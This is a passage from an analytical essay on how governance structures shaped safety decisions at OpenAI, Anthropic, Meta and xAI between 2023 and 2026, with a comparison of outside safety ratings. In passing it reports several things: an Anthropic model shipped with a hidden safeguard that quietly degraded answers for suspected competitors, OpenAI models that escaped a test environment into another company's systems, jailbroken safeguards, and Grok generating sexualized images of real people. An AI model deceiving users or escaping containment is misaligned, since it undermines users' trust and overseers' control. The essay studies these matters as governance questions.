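The delay is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model when its own staff object, but weaker evidence of the Foundation's power, because public accounts credit researchers and managers. The Safety and Security Committee may have pressed for the delay in private, as it had on earlier models. But a chief executive with no committee above him could have made the same choice, especially after several public incidents and with official inquiries likely.

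On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that frontier AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised the two principles:

- The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
- Before passing each threshold, a company must show that it has enough safeguards.

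They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

The proposal includes no number for the first limit and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so it does not constrain anyone yet. OpenAI wants shared rules because it believes cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, and it said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This matches the unilateralist's curse, in which one careful company can do little by itself. Still, the Foundation could make the idea a binding rule for OpenAI without waiting for competitors. Whether it does so would be a better test of the Foundation's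 influence than the proposal is.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and implied that Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, traces how this commitment weakened.

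| Date | Change | Valuation at the nearest known funding round |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The first version "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards fall behind | About $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Version 2.0 replaces some numerical thresholds with descriptions | $61.5 billion |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the commitment and adds nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review | $380 billion |
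| July 2026 | In version 3.4, Anthropic remains "free to" pause development | $965 billion |

From the start, Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise its commitments if other companies did not make similar ones. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, later defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The research organisation GovAI largely agreed, and pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. But it warned that companies with policies modelled on Anthropic's might follow its example.

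Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little to stop the others. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are moving fast, so an exception for that situation removes much of the promise's value.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives more weight to money, arguing that investors had paid for rapid growth and that a pause would have undermined the price they paid. Each revision came at a higher valuation, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because competition and the models' abilities also increased over those years.

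Anthropic's managers wanted this change, and nobody stopped them. Directors elected by the Trust did not have a majority on the board until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. The trustees could have objected publicly or privately, but there is no public record of whether they did.

Later versions gave the Trust some new powers. Under version 3.2, it can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. These rights help part-time overseers, who otherwise know only what the company tells them, but do not include a right to stop the next training run.

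Anthropic still has the option to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, according to Ma. Both were management decisions. That week a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

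Two days after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, ruling out mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

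Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 1.4% of the annual revenue rate it had announced earlier that month. It told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk.

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair process before imposing them. According to AllMind's account from early September, the dispute was not over, because the government had appealed against the March order and a separate designation under another law was still before the federal appeals court in Washington.

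This refusal is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a cost for a principle. Managers appear to have made the decision, and the Trust is not known to have pushed for it. Investors also did not test the company's insulation from their pressure. In May they invested at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times February's, so they evidently did not consider the refusal ruinous. The constitutional right that protected Anthropic in court would also protect an ordinary company.

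*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers reward restraint they can see, such as a public refusal, but cannot reward a decision not to train a model. If so, market pressure can support a company's limits on how people use its models while working against limits on building them, such as the pause promise.

### Mythos Preview and the June shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and by June about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access.

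According to a press report, Anthropic's trustees encouraged this restriction. If that is right, it is the only publicly reported case of the Trust influencing a release. But managers may have already decided to restrict access. Nothing suggests that the trustees threatened to use their main formal power, which is to replace directors. Restricting access meant giving up sales, but it also strengthened Anthropic's reputation with businesses that want a trustworthy AI company.

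The restriction on this class of model ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the order came after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a reported way around the safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but its shares carry almost no votes. That limit did not protect Anthropic against an appeal to the government.

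The government took an Anthropic model off the market against management's wishes, which neither the Trust nor any shareholder had done. Its evidence was classified, so the decision is hard to judge. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public technical account, thought the model had been working as intended.

### The founders take more votes

In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra voting power before its IPO. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Amodei owned about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-CEO taking a company public in recent decades. The founders eventually received a joint share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

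Managers wanted this change for themselves, and it would normally have needed board approval. If the board voted while one of the Trust's seats was vacant, the three directors in non-Trust seats could not have formed a majority without at least one director elected by the Trust. The Trust's directors therefore probably agreed to the plan, or at least did not unite against it.

They may have had good reason, since founders who care about safety could be better partners for the Trust than public shareholders who want quick growth. But the trustees exist partly to oversee those founders, who are now harder to outvote on anything that needs shareholders' approval. Investors bought the stock anyway, so the plan had no obvious financial cost.

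### Does formal control give way to staff and capital?

According to the theory of amoral drift, staff and large investors pull a company back towards profit. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is the strongest evidence that they do. The directors had full legal authority, but they lost the dispute once employees and Microsoft were ready to continue elsewhere. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise is a milder example, since managers loosened the commitment before anyone had tried to enforce it.

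But the same theory would have predicted that OpenAI would end nonprofit control in 2025, and OpenAI kept it. One reason is that employees could take their skills to Microsoft but could not take the charity's assets or settle its legal position. Another is that neither staff nor investors could replace the attorneys general or threaten to leave them with an empty company.

Timing also favoured the officials. OpenAI needed the states' agreement before it could restructure in 2025, so delay hurt the company. In 2023 each day of uncertainty had hurt the directors, because the board acted first and then had to survive the reaction. If this explanation is right, the right of OpenAI's committee to halt a model before release should hold up better than the Trust's power to replace directors once a dispute has begun. The committee's two successful delays are consistent with that, although it has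 not publicly refused a release outright.

The evidence for public enforcement is still thin, resting mainly on one negotiation in which the company got much of what it wanted. Officials can also use their power badly, as the government did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. Formal control probably changed the outcome in 2025 because someone outside the company was willing and able to enforce it. In most of the other episodes, managers did what they already wanted to do, so their decisions are little evidence of how strong the overseers are.

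### What the known episodes leave out

Open conflicts attract more attention than successful oversight, which often happens in private. Suppose a safety committee disagrees with managers 20 times. It wins 15 of the 18 disputes that stay private and loses the two that become public, so it succeeds 75% of the time. If outsiders hear about both public disputes and one in ten private ones, they will on average know of 1.5 wins in 3.8 disputes and think the committee succeeds only about 40% of the time. They would also miss cases where managers dropped a risky plan because they expected the committee to object.

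Other gaps in the record make oversight look better than it is. If managers never tell the board about a danger, the record will contain no dispute over it. Companies also have more reason to publicise restraint that impresses customers than to publicise a training run that went ahead despite internal objections.

Fable 5 shows how much outside scrutiny depends on what a company discloses. Anthropic released the model with a hidden safeguard that would make its answers worse for anyone suspected of using it to develop a competing frontier model. Researchers found a description of the safeguard in the model's 319-page documentation within hours. About a day later, Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users and apologised. If Anthropic had left out that description, outsiders might never have known about it.

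The public record is also thinner for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI's current and former leaders to testify about their disputes, including some that reflect badly on them and others that show how the committee operated. No comparable trial has required Anthropic's trustees to testify, so what the public knows about their influence comes mostly from Anthropic's documents and a few press reports.

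## Meta and xAI under their founders, 2023 to 2026

Neither Meta nor xAI has had a public boardroom fight like OpenAI's. Where the founder can replace the board, people who disagree with him mostly argue in private or leave. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the founders' decisions and the few cases where caution required them to give something up.

### Zuckerberg's bet on superintelligence

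In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception, and Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two talked for about 44 minutes, and that two days later Wang sent Zuckerberg a memo on how he would rebuild Meta's AI work. By the end of June Meta had agreed to pay more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang was running a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

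Meta made a much larger decision at the end of 2025, which Zuckerberg described on a podcast, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Meta was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion, and "we haven't seen the models yet," he recalled. He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Susan Li, the finance chief, took Wang aside several times to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". In Wang's account, she was pressing him to make the model good, which is different from opposing the spending.

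Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025. The company expects to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). If $140 billion of that were wasted, Zuckerberg, with his 13.5% stake, would bear about $19 billion of the loss and other shareholders about $121 billion.

Meta's directors could have objected. They knew at least part of the plan, because Wang's team argued for personal AI agents in a memo to the board, according to Huxiu's *Alexandr Wang揭秘Muse诞生内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Wang. But refusing the money would have meant opposing Mark Zuckerberg, who elects them.

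Zuckerberg's bet has gone well so far. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. The cost shows in Meta's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, which fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

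A company without a controlling founder might well have spent as much as Meta. Gerut cites estimates that technology companies' infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, an increase of 96%. The midpoint of Meta's forecast implies a 94% increase for the company. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, is also among the big spenders.

Founder control more plausibly explains why Meta was still competing in frontier AI. Zuckerberg had already put tens of billions of dollars into virtual worlds that few people wanted, and then Llama 4 disappointed. A chief executive who needed investors' support might not have got $140 billion for models that nobody had seen. Goshen and Hamdani defended founder control for cases much like this one, where founders have a vision they cannot prove.

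Whether the public benefits is less clear. Meta went from a failed model to the frontier in about 18 months, so one more company can now release a dangerous model, which worsens the unilateralist's curse.

### Refusing to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace of development in autumn 2026. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in an interview with the *Financial Times* that October. Forlini compared such a slowdown to a chain with a weak link, since one company that keeps going can make the others' restraint pointless.

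Zuckerberg had set out his reasons in August in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He argued that people who think AI is too dangerous to share end up proposing an extreme concentration of power, and that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has gone badly in the past. He also wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

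The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and OpenAI's founders had the same worry about Musk in 2017. But it also applies to Meta, where Zuckerberg decides every shareholder vote. He seems to have anticipated this objection. According to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a summary of the essay, he also proposed that an independent board take part in governing AI safety. Such a board would only be an adviser unless it could refuse a release and he could not dismiss its members or change its powers.

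Control by ordinary shareholders probably would not have produced a different answer on a slowdown. Wall Street liked Meta's prospects of earning money from Muse, and Meta's outside shareholders had voted down much milder AI proposals in May. A mission-bound body might have been more willing to slow down, since the leaders of both companies that have one were asking for a slowdown. However, a slowdown tends to preserve a lead, and those companies were ahead when their leaders asked for one.

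Founder control did change how many people have to be persuaded. If Zuckerberg changed his mind, Meta could join a slowdown the same day, but until he does, no one else at Meta can agree to one.

### From open weights to closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Meta released the weights of its main Llama models from 2023 onwards. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described Meta as the largest US company to let others modify its frontier models. In 2026 Meta began to withhold the weights of its strongest models.

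| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | Behind two open Chinese models on most benchmarks |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open, with few restrictions | A small model derived from Muse Spark |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | Close to the best in the world |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, with limits on commercial use | The strongest open American model, behind the best Chinese ones |

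Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The security reason is weak for Muse Spark because an attacker could already download a better model. SemiAnalysis' *The future of meta superintelligence* notes that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The security reason is much stronger for Muse Wonder, which came first in a cybersecurity ranking by the testing company Vals.

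Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights of its best model. It charges $20 or $100 a month for better versions of its Muse assistant, and competitors with those weights could undercut its prices. Withholding them was probably good for safety, but it is poor evidence that Zuckerberg will give up money for safety. He also does not seem to have come to favor secrecy. Kitson noted that Zuckerberg had recently suggested on another podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

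Muse Spark Open is better evidence of a sacrifice, though a small one. Meta gave it extra safety training because outsiders would run it without the company's own filters. Lambert thinks it is a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2. If so, the safety training lowered its score by about one point on a widely used index of model intelligence.

Meta was less careful about the timing of its full evaluation report. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that the model had met Meta's thresholds for release and that the full report would be available "soon". Meta had published detailed results in a shorter model card. If an outside reader found a serious flaw in the full report of a closed model, Meta could correct or withdraw that model, but it cannot recall open weights that others have downloaded. The full report on an open-weight model is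 therefore most useful before the release.

### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI, which was new in this version. Wang, as Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign each model a risk level based on the risk it would pose without safeguards.

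- A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta may release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".
- A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it could contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk. Meta may continue development only if the risk is "within acceptable levels".

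In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model at the first of these levels and would stop development at the second. The measures are now "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations". The practical change may be smaller than the change in wording, because safeguards still have to come first. But Meta, like Anthropic, now writes about proceeding under conditions where it used to write about stopping.

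Once the safeguards have been tested, Wang or the Director can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more protection. Another passage in the framework requires Wang's approval, and the Director works under him. So the person responsible for getting Meta to the frontier also decides whether its models are safe enough to release. Altman has a similar conflict at OpenAI, but a committee there can overrule him. Meta's board has a general duty to oversee compliance, but the framework gives it no specific role in approving a release.

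Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to an internal compliance team, the Director and Wang, so Wang would receive any complaint about himself. By October Meta was using a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so some of these details may have changed.

Wang's team at Meta built a prototype of the Muse assistant within about two weeks in February 2026, then spent seven months making it reliable, testing it on more than a hundred capabilities. Such an assistant can act for its user, for example by buying things, so its mistakes would harm customers. They would also drive customers away, so a company interested only in profit might have waited just as long. Meta also postponed the model it had planned to release in March, but is not known to have given safety as the reason.

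### Musk's warnings and the release of Grok 4

Musk said in 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He set up xAI the same month. He later said he would have preferred a pause but thought it unrealistic, so he would build a truth-seeking AI, which he expected to be safer.

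This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic's founders made a similar case for building what they feared. But Musk had little to lose from a pause in March 2023, because xAI had no model yet and a halt would have given it time to catch up. The following year, he supported a California AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. That is better evidence of his sincerity, because the bill would have applied to xAI as well.

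xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing any results of safety tests. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card six weeks after the release, on 20 August, and described filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The company had therefore done some of the work, but for six weeks the public had to trust it.

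Nobody outside Musk's control could have made xAI publish sooner. Until it dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, xAI had to report yearly on its social and environmental impact, though it could write the report itself. Companies that founders do not control also publish documents late or not at all. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier one.

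Grok 4 also showed how a founder's opinions can end up in a product. Users found that the model sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Unlike the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors feared, the behaviour was easy to see and probably accidental, but it was outsiders who discovered it, after the release.

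### The sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and sometimes of children, and many of the images appeared on X. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok.

In January xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people. Reuters reported in April, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the measures worked only partly. In February Reuters had found that Grok would still make such images even when told that the person had not consented, and NBC News found more such images in April.

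By then authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere were investigating, and Ireland's data protection regulator had opened an inquiry. French prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning in April, but he did not appear. SpaceX warned prospective investors that such inquiries could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

A board that could dismiss the chief executive would probably have acted sooner, because it would have had a strong financial reason to intervene. Grok's images mainly hurt people outside the company, as a disaster would in the example of the $10 billion model, but they also exposed the company to lawsuits, fines and bans, so investors and the public both had reasons to want them stopped. US lawmakers had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores.

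xAI imposed the January restrictions after the outcry, so they are better evidence that Musk responds to outside pressure than that he restrains himself. They do show some caution, since they limited a feature people were using.

Musk mostly fears human extinction, and he could sincerely fear it while neglecting a different harm. Still, these images were a simpler problem than controlling an AI more capable than people, because the harm was visible and xAI could have switched the feature off. xAI's slow response gives little reason to expect it to act faster on a danger that is disputed or hidden.

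### Departures, rebuilding and spending

In February 2026, while these investigations were under way, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Most of xAI's co-founders left between then and late March. Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained that SpaceX's amended prospectus of 3 June mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's remark. It also asked whether SpaceX should have checked if xAI had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already criticised the company's governance.

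Nearly all of xAI's founding team left without weakening Musk's control, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 the staff's threat to leave was enough to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman within days. The xAI departures fit Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 warning that their ability to quit would not restrain Musk indefinitely, although xAI's co-founders are not known to have left over safety. Their departures may also have removed people who were willing to contradict him.

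Musk could also draw on SpaceX, a much larger company, to pay for the rebuilding. AI reportedly took about 60% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025. That would be about $12 billion out of $20 billion or about $20 billion out of $33 billion, depending on whether the reported figure of about $20 billion is the total or AI's share.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) restates the company's accounts to include xAI's results from before the merger. xAI was still a separate company in 2025, so the 60% figure for that year shows what kind of company SpaceX's board agreed to take on. It does not show that the board diverted 60% of SpaceX's budget from rockets to AI.

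Some of this computing power now serves xAI's competitors. By July 2026 the AI business was selling about $26 billion of it a year to Anthropic and Google, according to SemiAnalysis. Musk had not slowed down for safety reasons, but the sales show that a founder who builds too many data centres can sell the spare capacity.

### Different founders, similar powers

Zuckerberg and Musk have almost the same freedom from shareholders but have used it differently. Meta presented its safety findings for Muse Spark on launch day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), and named the officials who approve releases. xAI took six weeks to publish its findings on Grok 4. The difference may come from the founders' characters. It may also come from Meta's age and size, since a company with two decades of regulatory trouble has more lawyers and procedures than one founded in 2023.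 In either case, founder control did not determine how careful each company was.

Quick decisions by a founder are easiest to defend when they can be undone. Meta could rent out or sell surplus data centres at a loss, and it could withdraw Muse Wonder from its servers. But it cannot recall Muse Spark Open, and xAI cannot recall images that people have already copied. This suggests requiring independent approval only for irreversible decisions, which would be a narrower remedy than taking away a founder's votes.

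Penalties imposed afterwards are a poor substitute for checks on a founder's control. On 21 October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data, a scandal that broke in 2018. Meta plans to appeal. Its shares rose by as much as 7% after it published its results later that day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

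These decisions can't be compared with those of a Meta without Zuckerberg or an xAI without Musk, and the companies with mission-bound structures are an imperfect substitute. The most serious publicly known escape of AI models from a test environment into another company's systems involved OpenAI, which a charity controls. Meta and xAI may have contained their models better, had models less capable of escaping, or disclosed less about what went wrong.

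## Safety ratings of the companies compared

Several outside organisations have graded AI companies on safety, asking the same questions about each one. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two with mission-bound structures, usually score higher than Meta and xAI. Their structures may be the reason, but the ratings also depend on how much each company publishes and on what its founders originally wanted.

### The AI Safety Index

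The most detailed rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose newest edition came out in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it organised the 2023 open letter on pausing AI training that Musk signed. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six domains:

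- risk assessment, which covers how a company tested its current models for dangerous abilities
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, which covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers
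- information sharing, which covers disclosure and lobbying

The reviewers graded against fixed standards, and each decided how to weight the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4, a B as 3 and an F as 0. The table includes scores from two earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July and December 2025.

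| Company | Who controls it | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Governance grade in each edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust and the founders | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | A−, B−, B |
| OpenAI | A charity | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C−, C+, C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | D, C−, C− |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D−, D, D+ |
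| xAI | Musk | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | C−, D, F |

No company has scored above a C+ overall in these three editions. Existential safety is the domain closest to the disasters that make control of these companies important, and the highest grade for it in July 2026 was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta and xAI failed.

Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between December and July, but its score fell by only 0.03. If five reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer could cause a drop of that size by grading OpenAI a full letter lower in that domain (1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.03). Two reviewers had also left the panel since December, and a new one had joined.

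The changes at Meta and xAI are too large to dismiss in this way, but they partly reflect which companies answered the survey. Meta answered in 2026 but not for the December edition, while xAI answered for December but not in 2026. Based on the published grades, about 45% to 75% of xAI's fall came from governance and information sharing, where not answering lowers a company's grades most. But the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and failed it on current harms partly because of Grok's sexualised images.

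The newest grades are also somewhat out of date, because their evidence predates the Anthropic founders' special voting share, the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, and Meta's return to the frontier with Muse Wonder.

### Other ratings and the Seoul promises

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rated the same five companies in July 2025. It looked at how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". Its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments.

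These numbers separate the mission-bound companies from the others more sharply than the index does. But the two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in the index's safety-framework domain and draws on some of the same evidence.

A test of actual safeguards also favoured the mission-bound companies. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. I would give this test more weight than a grade for a written policy, although it covers only one kind of safety and leaves out Meta.

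Checks on whether companies keep their promises show less of a divide. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). All five companies in the table now have a published framework. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, made the same promise but had not published one as of mid-2026.

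The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Two of the four have mission-bound structures, so the form of control made no visible difference to whether companies kept this pledge. xAI was not among the four, but the reviewers considered its risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected them to release decisions.

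AI companies in general have a mixed record on voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on promises to mark AI-generated content, such as by watermarking it, and worst on promises to protect their models' weights from theft. This may be partly because outsiders can see a watermark but mostly can't see how well weights are protected.

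### Google DeepMind, the awkward case

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is under founder control, as Meta is. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes through ten-vote shares. Yet Google DeepMind's score of 2.01 is much closer to OpenAI's 2.28 than to Meta's 1.32, so the companies do not divide simply into safe mission-bound ones and unsafe founder-controlled ones.

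In July 2026, the average score was 2.47 for the two mission-bound companies and 0.99 for the founder-controlled companies, Meta and xAI, a gap of about 1.5 points. If Google DeepMind is also counted as founder-controlled, that group's average rises to 1.33 and the gap shrinks to about 1.1.

A defender of the simple division could answer that Page and Brin are a different kind of controlling founder, because neither has a majority alone and neither has run Alphabet since 2019. Professional managers make the daily decisions, and the founders would have to agree with each other to overrule them at a shareholder vote. This distinction is fair and suggests that the danger lies more in one person having both the votes and the chief executive's job than in founder control as such, though one company is far too little evidence to establish this.

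A simpler explanation is the companies' safety work. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute attributed the lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in existential safety largely to their safety research and their broader plans for managing frontier risks. A company can build a strong group of safety researchers under any form of control, if the people in charge want one.

### Do the ratings reward the structure itself?

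One of the index's four governance indicators assesses whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. Mechanisms such as public benefit corporation status raise a company's score, so using that score to show that mission-bound structures make companies safer would be partly circular.

The indicator also leaves out founder control. The evidence given to reviewers described Meta only as a "for-profit company" and Google DeepMind as a for-profit company that is part of Google. It did not mention their founders' votes, so reviewers had no information for judging founder control as protection from short-term pressure.

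A company's structure probably has only a small direct effect on its overall score. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, an A instead of an F for structure would add about 0.17 points (4 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), while Anthropic leads Meta by 1.34 points.

Removing the whole governance domain gives a more cautious estimate. The December 2025 edition includes exact scores for each domain, so the ranking is easy to recalculate.

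| Company | Published score, December 2025 | Without governance | Without governance and information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.64 | 2.37 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

In that edition, excluding the governance scores leaves the companies in the same order. Excluding the information-sharing scores as well removes OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, leaving the two tied, and puts Meta ahead of xAI. Anthropic ranks first in both cases, so its lead does not depend on credit for its structure or openness.

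The July 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, but each letter covers a narrow range of scores (a B, for example, is at least 3.0 and below 3.3). Without the governance domain, Google DeepMind would have scored at most 2.08 and OpenAI at least 2.27, and all five companies would again have ranked in the same order. OpenAI would also have stayed ahead of Google DeepMind without the information sharing domain.

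The recalculated scores still partly reflect governance structure, because the safety-framework domain includes questions about who has authority over risk. In that domain, the reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the internal Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over releases. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

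The other three governance indicators concern whistleblowers. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 points, from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. But the reviewers thought Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company. They also found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not followed their own policies.

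The ratings also reflect the institute's own preferences. Of the ten information-sharing indicators, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey and another records whether it endorsed an institute-backed call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

### Structure or the founders' motives?

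Five companies are too few to show that structure matters, even if the ratings are accurate. If control had no effect and every order were equally likely, the two mission-bound companies would take the top two places one time in ten. Adding the four Chinese and French companies in the index would reduce that to one in 36, but those companies also operate under different laws and differ in resources and disclosure practices. The three editions and SaferAI's ratings are not four independent tests, because they cover the same companies and rely on much the same evidence.

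More companies would not solve the deeper problem, which is that founders choose their structures. Suppose half of all AI founders care a lot about safety and their companies score 2.5, while the other half do not and their companies score 1.0, whatever the structure. Suppose also that 80% of the first group choose a mission-bound structure, compared with 20% of the second. The average scores would then be

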